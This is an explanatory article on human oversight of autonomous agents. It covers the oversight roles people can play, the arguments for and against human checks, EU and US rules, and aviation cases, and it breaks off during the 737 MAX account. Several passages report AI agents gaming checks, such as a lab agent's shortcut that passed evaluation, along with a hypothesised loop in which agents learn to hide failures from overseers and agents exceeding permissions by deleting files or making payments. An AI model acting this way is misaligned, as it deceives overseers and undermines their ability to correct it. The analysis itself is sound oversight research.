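# Human Oversight and Explanation of Autonomous Agents in Safety-Critical Teams

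## Autonomous agents and the people who work with them

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that senses its situation, chooses actions and carries them out without a person directing each one. Examples include robotaxis, many drones, and software agents that write code and operate computers. A system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft is a borderline case, since the machine picks the manoeuvre but the pilot flies it. Bad choices by some agents can kill people or wipe a database that nobody can restore, so the organisations that run them usually ask someone to watch them, correct them or work alongside them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. An overseer is a person who does this work.

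The word "agent" is defined in several ways. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, which covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. That would include a thermostat. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition even among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI stresses that the system completes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, distinguish autonomy from plain automation, which follows preprogrammed rules and copes badly with unforeseen situations. This distinction is a matter of degree, but it is the useful one for an overseer,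 because nobody has written down what an autonomous agent will do in each case.

### A search robot at a junction

Suppose a robot enters a damaged building to find one casualty, who lies in either the east wing or the west wing. The robot stands at the junction and cannot see into either wing. Engineers describe such problems with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this model from operations research into AI. The robot example uses the numbers from that paper's own small example, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other.

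The *state* is the casualty's true location, either the east wing or the west wing. An *action* is something the robot can do, which here means entering the east wing, entering the west wing, or staying put and listening. The *reward* is a number that scores each action in each state, and the designers choose these numbers to reflect what they care about. Reaching the casualty scores +10. Entering the wrong wing scores −100, because the casualty may die as a result of the delay. Listening scores −1 each time, and the microphone indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time.

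*Belief* is the set of probabilities the robot gives to the states it cannot see directly. It starts at 0.5 for each wing. A sound from the east then shifts it by Bayes' rule:

$$b(\text{east}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

A second sound from the east brings it to about 0.97. *Generalized Object Search* (2023), on robots that look for things they cannot see, defines belief the same way, as a distribution over states given everything the robot has done and observed. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief contains all the information the history provides about the present state, so the robot can discard the log.

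A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action from what it knows. If $b$ is its belief in east, entering the east wing has an expected reward of $10b - 100(1-b)$. That comes to −45 before any listening, −6.5 after one sound from the east and +6.7 after two. Listening has a reward of −1, which entering matches at a belief of 0.9, so a robot with one action left should enter a wing only when it is more than 90 percent sure. A robot with no deadline should wait until it is more certain. At a belief of 0.97, listening again has an expected reward of about 7.8, including the penalty for any further listening, compared with 6.7 for entering. Two robots with the same belief and rewards can therefore rightly act differently because one has less time, but a person watching sees only that one moves and the other stands still.

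### How agents decide

Agents can arrive at a policy in quite different ways, and the difference affects what an overseer can inspect.

A planner decides what to do by searching a model of the task. Its designers supply the states, the effects of each action, the reliability of the sensors and the rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues' algorithm works backwards. It finds the best action for every belief when one step remains, uses the resulting values to find the best action when two steps remain, and continues until a further step hardly changes the answer. In the tiger problem, with later rewards counting for somewhat less, the plan reached its final structure at step 56. The weak point is the model. If the designers didn't include the possibility that the casualty has left the building, the robot will never consider it, however long it listens.

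In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error instead of following a supplied plan. It tries actions, often in simulation, without being told which are right, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Learning is hard largely because the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. The trained policy is commonly a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions. A search robot trained this way might well pause at the junction for good reason, yet contain no number that an engineer could identify as its confidence in the eastern route.

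Some agents are built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as the model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls the tools and feeds the results back. The harness loops through reasoning, acting and observing with no person in between. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to keep the memory, often as text inserted into the next prompt. In the terms used for the search robot, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model's internal parameters as the policy, which acts on the history of the interaction. This set-up does not require an explicit belief. The robot's log might contain a sentence saying that the east wing is more likely, but that sentence may or may not have influenced the robot's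 choice.

Real systems mix these methods. Van Duijn and colleagues describe harnesses that search a tree of possible reasoning steps, and others that use reinforcement learning to change the model's parameters. Lassiter and Bent review an older division between deliberative agents that reason over a symbolic picture of the world, reactive agents that follow condition-action rules, and hybrids of the two. Still, an engineer can generally inspect a planner's belief and assumptions, but has mostly behaviour to examine in a learned policy, and behaviour plus a lot of fluent text in a language-model agent.

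### What the person does

Attempts to grade the division of labour go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the history from that scale to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers now use. Feng and colleagues instead grade agents by the user's role. In their example, the agent, its tools and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) stay the same, and only the role changes. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator splits the plan with the agent and can take over its share at any time. A consultant comments and answers questions while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer has an activity log and an emergency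 off-switch. Because the agent's abilities are the same in every role, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers decide how autonomous an agent is, separately from how capable it is.

People can work with the search robot in several ways. An incident commander who must press a button before the robot enters either wing is *in the loop*, meaning the agent may not act until a person approves. If the robot goes in by itself while the commander watches the video and can halt it, the commander is *on the loop*. The robot might also stop to ask whether the east staircase will bear its weight, then use the answer to make its own decision; driverless-car companies use remote assistance in much the same way. A firefighter might work beside the robot, searching the west wing while it searches the east. Or the commander could rule out certain rooms before the search begins and then attend to something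 else. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that railway operators are exploring a version of this last role, in which software reschedules the trains by itself and supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as the delay thresholds.

A person's input to an agent also varies in how binding it is. An override replaces the agent's decision, while a suggestion is advice the agent may weigh and need not follow. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) illustrates a suggestion with a pilot who is flying low, knows of another aircraft to the left, and hears an air traffic controller recommend a left turn. The pilot considers what would make a left turn sensible, such as high ground ahead, and revises their picture of the situation rather than simply obeying.

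"Human in the loop" often has a looser meaning than the one above because the phrase has several origins, of which Mitchell and colleagues trace three. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human gave feedback to train the model. With today's software agents, one click on an "approve" button can serve all three purposes, and the user who clicks it also just wants the task finished. A company that promises a human in the loop may be promising any of these roles.

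Two concepts from the study of automation describe what can go wrong with the person in any of these roles. *Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For the commander, that means seeing smoke on the video, understanding that it comes from the only staircase in the east wing and expecting the robot's way out to close within minutes. Someone who has spent an hour glancing at an uneventful screen may lack this awareness. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss what it does not flag, as when the commander follows the robot's arrow east despite a neighbour's report that the casualty sleeps in the west wing. Under the European Union's AI Act, overseers are expected to stay alert to this bias. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lists loss of situation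 awareness and over-trust among the foreseeable drawbacks of working with automation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that better automation makes the human backup worse (the "irony of automation").

### When mistakes are hard to undo

A setting is safety-critical when an error can do severe or irreversible harm. Such settings also tend to allow little time to act, and failures in them tend to be rare, both of which make the overseer's job harder.

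Time pressure can be defined fairly exactly in power grid control. Mussi and colleagues describe a "Last Time To Decide" for each possible action, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded power line will overheat and disconnect automatically in ten minutes, and the remedy takes seven minutes to work. The operator then has three minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and choose what to do. Deciding too late can cause harm well beyond the original fault, because failures in these networks tend to spread. Similarly, on a busy railway, one local rescheduling decision can disturb traffic across the whole network.

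Software agents also belong in this section, even though they move nothing physical. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that silently delete files, make unauthorised payments or publish private data. They add that testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions, because the appeal of these agents is that nobody has to specify the sequences. Rare failures add to the difficulty, since testers see few cases of a failure that occurs once in ten thousand runs, and overseers get almost no practice in spotting it.

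### Three views of what the person is for

On one view, a human should decide on high-stakes actions and answer for them, whatever the agent recommends or does in routine matters. On a second view, human checks are too weak to rely on, so an agent has to be safe even when nobody catches its mistakes. On a third, the person and the agent are partners, and each contributes knowledge the other lacks.

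The views overlap more than they first appear to. Mitchell and colleagues sharply criticize present-day oversight as weak, yet they want developers to repair it with interfaces and working routines that keep overseers alert. On the partnership side, Kong and colleagues cite four commitments that Gary Klein and co-workers consider necessary for teamwork with machines: an agreement to work together, actions that each side can predict, a willingness to take direction, and common ground. The willingness to take direction partly accepts the view that the person decides, and Hagos and colleagues go further by leaving overall control of the mission with the human.

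Where the views disagree, much depends on questions that experiments can address. Authority over an agent is of little use if the person holding it does not notice when the agent is wrong, or cannot keep up with an agent that acts faster than anyone can read, or with twenty such agents. Partnership requires a way for human suggestions to influence the agent's decisions. How to do this is fairly clear for a planner with an explicit belief, but much less clear for a neural network. Partnership also requires a rule for when the agent should follow a suggestion it has reason to think is mistaken. Under all three views, it matters whether a robot that heads west when the commander pointed east can give a true reason that the commander can check before the time to decide runs out.

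## The case for keeping a person in charge

People who want a human to decide on high-stakes actions have four main reasons. People can handle situations the designers did not foresee. Some choices depend on values, and a machine should not make them. Someone must be accountable for what happens. And a person who can stop an agent limits the damage from any mistake, whatever caused it. One can accept any of these arguments and reject the others, and each requires the person to do something different.

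### Situations nobody planned for

Suppose the casualty has climbed out of a window and is sitting on the kerb, a possibility missing from the search robot's model. The robot's arithmetic may be correct and still give a 97 percent probability that the casualty is in the east wing. A commander who looks up from the video and sees someone in a nightshirt across the street can correct the error at once. This argument holds even if people are no more accurate than machines overall, provided they sometimes have relevant knowledge that the designers left out and use it when the agent is badly wrong.

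The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning bunker near Moscow one night in September 1983. The warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told headquarters that the system was malfunctioning instead of reporting an attack. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar showed nothing. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who call for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons have someone like Petrov in mind.

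Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a machine's alarm for reasons the machine could not consider, and that a great deal can depend on it. But it is very weak evidence of how often people manage this. If one kind of officer rejects half of all false alarms and another rejects 95 percent, Petrov's decision favours the second kind by a ratio of only 1.9 to 1 (0.95 / 0.5). Even that is generous, since people retell the story because of how it ended. And because there was no real attack, an officer who dismissed every alarm out of habit would have looked just as wise that night.

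Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. He also thought his colleagues, professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, would have passed the alarm on. If he was right about them, the safeguard was Petrov himself more than the rule that an officer had to be on duty.

A recent incident points the other way. In September 2026, as Keating recounts, CNN reported that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an "entirely false" intelligence report. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error. People had passed an AI-assisted mistake up the chain. But the public account leaves unclear how the analyst used the AI and how the error was discovered, so a human check may also have worked, but late. Neither story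 can replace measurements of how often people catch errors, which later sections discuss.

### Choices that turn on values

The search robot's 90 percent threshold for using its last action to enter a wing depends on the score of −100 for a wrong entry. If the designers change that score to −20, the threshold falls to about 63 percent, and the robot goes in after a single sound. No sensor can establish which score is right, because the choice depends on how bad a wrong entry is compared with how good a rescue is. Defenders of human authority think people should make such choices.

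Human designers arguably made this decision when they picked the numbers, and for many machines that is surely enough. This argument is less convincing when cases differ in morally important ways that the score does not capture. The law of war, for example, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. There is no agreed way to convert one into the other, so the commander has to weigh them for each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023), in its review of American policy on autonomous weapons, calls human judgment essential for ensuring compliance with the law of war.

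Some hold a stronger version, in which the quality of the machine's decisions doesn't matter. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack both morality and mortality. His objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, so no test of accuracy could refute it. The argument is also fairly narrow, since it concerns deliberate killing, and it is hard to see what it implies for a robotaxi's braking decisions.

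### The power to stop

A person who doesn't know what an agent should do may still see that it is doing something terrible. If the agent does harm at a steady rate, the total harm is that rate multiplied by the time someone takes to notice and stop it. A software agent that wrongly deletes 50 files a minute destroys 150 if its user halts it after three minutes, and 24,000 if it runs for eight hours overnight. Stopping it limits the harm whether the cause is a bug, an intruder or a badly chosen reward, and the user doesn't have to work out which.

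The power is of little use if the agent can disable it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, from the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, accordingly calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override and for the system to respond to the human operator.

Stopping an agent helps most when harm accumulates. It does nothing about harm that arrives in one step, such as a missile launch, where only approval beforehand would help. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a robotaxi halts on a level crossing. Where neither problem arises, a person on the loop is enough, which is a less demanding role than the one the other three arguments support.

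### Someone must answer for it

When an agent kills someone, the family will want to know who is responsible, and a court may want to punish someone. Punishing software makes little sense, the designers may not have foreseen the action, and the user may not have chosen it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Requiring a person to make the decision looks like a simple way to close the gap, because someone will always have made the decision.

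One assumption behind that solution is that others will hold the person responsible rather than blame the machine. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested this in four online experiments with about 1,800 participants. Each participant read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. Half read about a human working with an AI system, and half about two humans working together. They then read that an internal investigation had found that the team made a mistake, but not which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number put more of it on the human (or, in the human-only teams, on one particular human). Some participants imagined being that human, and others judged from outside.

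| Experiment | Point of view | The team's mistake | Participants | Human's score, AI partner | Human's score, human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team member | Discriminatory lending | 302 | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | Observer | Falsified client finances | 602 (both versions) | 65 | 51 |
| 2 | Observer | Wrong file numbers | 602 (both versions) | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Team member | Loans clients could not repay | 296 | 59 | 48 |
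| 4 | Observer | Discriminatory lending | 601 (both versions) | 64 | 55 |
| 4 | Team member | Discriminatory lending | 601 (both versions) | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the human 7 to 13 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was another human. They did this even when it meant blaming themselves, and the seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. Nyilasy and colleagues favour the explanation that people see an AI as having little freedom to act otherwise. In the second experiment, participants rated the human's relative autonomy at about 71 with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. That difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point overall effect, leaving more than half unexplained.

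The results call for caution because nobody had actually made a loan or stood to lose a job, the researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, and findings about a bank's back office may not apply to a cockpit. Another important limitation is that the sliders divided blame only between the two team members, so participants could not blame the bank or the company that sold it the AI. The results are decent evidence of how people split blame between a human and an AI partner, but they don't show how much people would blame either one if they could also blame the organisation.

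It also matters whether the person in charge feels responsible, since a sense of responsibility is supposed to help make them careful. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flight videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as a failed camera or bad weather. Six actions then appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a support system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the last video every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility.

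Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other groups, and felt that they had understood less and had less causal influence on it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so the effect seems to depend on having some choice rather than on the number of options. Formally, the one-option group did have a choice, because they could reject the action. But participants across all groups rejected every option in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, presumably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

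In this experiment, the one-option group made the best decisions, even though its members felt least responsible and their role was the closest to pressing an "approve" button. Cutting six options to four or two did not measurably help. The participants were not trained operators, and the support system never removed the right answer when one existed, so a real system with its own errors would show a smaller safety advantage.

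### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish raised the best-known objection to the argument from responsibility. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, but this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The operator takes the blame because they were closest to the accident and had formal authority, even if they had little power to prevent it.

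Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but a lamp on the control panel suggested that it had closed because the lamp showed only that the command to close had been sent. On Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and did not work out what was wrong in the few minutes they had. All 228 people on board died. The operators made real errors in both cases, but Elish complains that public accounts dwelt on those errors and paid much less attention to the design that made them likely.

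If Elish is right, putting a person in charge can formally close the responsibility gap but give victims the wrong person to blame. The loan experiments are consistent with this worry, since participants shifted blame toward the human without evidence of fault. But they don't test it, because the scenarios never varied how much control the human had. Faas and colleagues did vary control, but asked only the overseers themselves. A direct test would show outside observers the same drone crash, tell some that the overseer had six options and others that there was only one, and let them also blame the developer or the operating company. If observers blamed the one-option overseer just as much, that would strongly support Elish.

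Defenders of human authority can reply that responsibility requires real control, so their view does not justify using a person as a crumple zone. In the account Faas and colleagues use, a person is responsible for an outcome only if their actions contributed to it and they understood the situation well enough. A commander who has five seconds and one blurred video to decide whether to approve the robot's choice fails the second condition and arguably the first. Sarah Sterz and co-workers, whose work Faas and colleagues follow, argue that oversight based on such pseudo-choices should not count as compliance with the AI Act.

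This reply succeeds, but it narrows the original argument. If the person at the button lacks time, information or a workable alternative, responsibility belongs with whoever did have control, such as the manager who bought the robot and set the five-second limit. The need to hold someone responsible therefore supports having a person in charge, but it does not show that this person should approve each action.

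### What the rules require

Article 14 of the AI Act comes close to writing real control into law. It covers "high-risk" systems, and the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
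- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state"

The first three items concern understanding and the last two concern causal influence, which are roughly the two conditions for responsibility. The list does not cover how much time the overseer must have. Article 14 also does not generally require a human in the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exemptions for uses such as policing and border control.

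None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include managing road traffic and electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies would use to comply, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

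The Act's scope is also fairly narrow. *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also leaves a further group of products largely outside Article 14. In the 2024 Act, that group included cars, trains and civil aircraft. Lawmakers are to take the Act's requirements into account when they write the separate rules for those products. For now, a robotaxi company would look to vehicle law for its oversight duties.

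American policy on weapons is older and vaguer. Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds targets by itself, so a person need not approve each target. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase still lacks a clear definition.

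In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the phrase into law and make it more specific. Weapons would need to let operators supervise and stop them, have a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

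The United States and China jointly stated in 2024 that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, as Keating notes. That agreement covers only the launch itself. It would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, where people kept the authority to act but had been given wrong information.

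## The case against relying on a human check

A person can stop a runaway agent only if they notice the problem, understand it and still know how to take over. Critics of human oversight think automation erodes all three abilities. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about process plants and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*, and later critics build on it.

### How automation weakens its backup

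Designers automate a process partly because they regard human operators as unreliable. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Bainbridge divides this remaining work into watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice, and will then struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also take over only after something has gone wrong, when the job takes more skill than usual.

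A human check also requires knowledge. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack this experience. Learning the plant's current state also takes time. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to an alarm may have to act before getting that feel.

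Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Designers can add an alarm, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. They can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer decides faster than a person can and considers more factors, the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task".

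Greater reliability also leaves the operator with less practice at handling failures. If an autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours and a pilot flies 500 hours a year, the pilot deals with a failure every two years. If the autopilot becomes ten times more reliable, the gap grows to twenty years. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

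Better automation can still make flying safer overall, even if pilots become worse at handling failures. Suppose the pilot mishandles one failure in ten before the improvement and six in ten after it. Fatal errors still fall, from one in 10,000 hours to about one in 16,700. But an engineer who assumed that the pilot was as good as ever would have predicted one in 100,000 hours, which is six times too optimistic. The argument is therefore mainly against assuming that the human check remains as reliable as before, rather than against automation itself. The six-in-ten figure is invented, and Bainbridge gives no real one. The half-hour limit on attention came from experiments, but the claim about the next generation of operators was a forecast.

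### Rules that ask for more than people can do

A law that requires people to check a machine's decisions may backfire if they cannot do it well. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents on software that helps officials make decisions, for example by scoring defendants for judges or flagging families for child-protection investigators. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two disputed American risk-scoring tools. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State allows some government uses of face recognition if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". According to Green, the great majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably do what such policies require.

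Green's more distinctive claim is that these rules make bad systems acceptable. Officials who would hesitate to adopt an error-prone tool can feel comfortable adopting it if a person makes the final decision. If that person catches few errors, the rule has allowed a faulty tool into use and shifted the blame to a junior employee. Green discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. This safeguard works only if judges can discount a doubtful score by roughly the right amount, and Green thinks the evidence suggests they can't.

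The argument depends on what officials would have done without the rule. If they would have rejected the tool, the rule does harm. If they would have used it anyway, even a reviewer who catches one error in ten does a little good. Green's survey covers what the policies require, so it cannot show what officials would have done without them. The claim that oversight rules lend legitimacy to faulty systems is plausible, but Green did not measure this effect.

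### Agents that wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to software agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge's operators lost skill because the machine did the work. As a customer, the user of a software agent also has an interest in approving its requests. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents relied on the agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a bug.

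Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a feedback loop could make human checks less reliable. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. A tired user quickly approves a short, confident plan that an alert one might question. If training counts each approval as a success, the next version of the agent will tend to write smoother and more confident plans, even if no developer intends this. Users will examine those plans less closely, so their approvals will become an even poorer guide to whether a plan is sound. An agent that can predict what users rarely inspect could also learn to confine its failures to those areas.

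The loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues report no measurement of it. Researchers could test it by training two copies of an agent, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from reviewers at the end of a long shift, and comparing how often each copy hides a failure. Much of the evidence for the broader claim about mental decline is indirect. In one study they cite, people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced connectivity between brain regions, but this doesn't show that people overseeing an agent would miss more errors. A more convincing study would follow the same overseers for months, plant errors in the agent's work and count how many they caught, alongside a comparison group that worked without agents.

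Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach similar conclusions from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went back through the agent's steps.

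A reviewer who checked only the answer would have approved a method that could fail badly on the next set of flies. But checking the steps takes far longer. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to produce a one-line answer. A user reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to get through them.

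Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. In the systems they observed, developers put more effort into ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, than into giving users the knowledge and visibility to judge when to use them. The fruit-fly case shows that a correct answer can hide a bad method, but fieldwork of this kind cannot establish how often that happens. Human review worked in that case because the scientists had time and expertise, and nothing was in danger.

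### Three replies to the critics

Mitchell and colleagues consider whether people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They object that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often as part of a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Authorising actions is harder than judging documents, but that does not rule out improvement. How much people improve with practice is an open empirical question.

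Another objection is that the problem is poor tools, and that better explanations and logs will fix it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend several such tools. But they point out that a tired person may not read an explanation closely, and that explanations can increase trust in a wrong answer. A better interface also can't shorten a ten-hour shift or stop an employer from assigning the review to someone without the relevant expertise. This seems right, though it leaves open how much of the problem better tools could solve.

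Some people expect alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has shown alignment to be that reliable, that laws and safety frameworks currently call for oversight, and that an agent flexible enough to serve many people will sometimes fail them. They also doubt that training on human preferences can replace oversight, since people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less careful. Their argument is strong for general-purpose agents but weaker for a narrow task that a machine does more reliably than any available person, where a human check might add nothing or even do harm.

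### Letting the machine act

Bainbridge accepted that when a fault develops within seconds and without warning, as it can in a nuclear reactor, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is based on the same reasoning. A tight turn can drain blood from a pilot's brain and cause a blackout. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the normal pull of gravity (8 G). The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while the instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The student was less than four seconds from death when Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright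 and made it climb.

The system continually predicts the jet's path from its position and altitude and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls a 5 G climb and then returns control to the pilot. Its designers at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) gave it three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept taking control would be dangerous or useless. The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

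The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme and nearly abandoned it because of accident data that did not account for flying hours. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, led a review from 2003 that found this omission, and he added the missing hours. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

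According to Shapiro, the system performed 1,670 automatic climbs in 103 test flights without a failure. That record is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560, but a pilot who is unconscious four seconds from the ground has no better option. The Air Force began using the system in 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pilot counts already exceed the 10 lives the Air Force had forecast the system would save over the F-16's remaining service life.

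These counts come from organisations that built or bought the system, and they leave out any crashes it failed to prevent. Crash rates per flying hour, with and without the system, would be better evidence. Still, the case for Auto GCAS is strong, because in a rescue like the student's it is fairly clear that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also let software move an aircraft's nose, with disastrous results. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

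That sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again, more than twenty times, until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another faulty reading set off the same sequence on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157.

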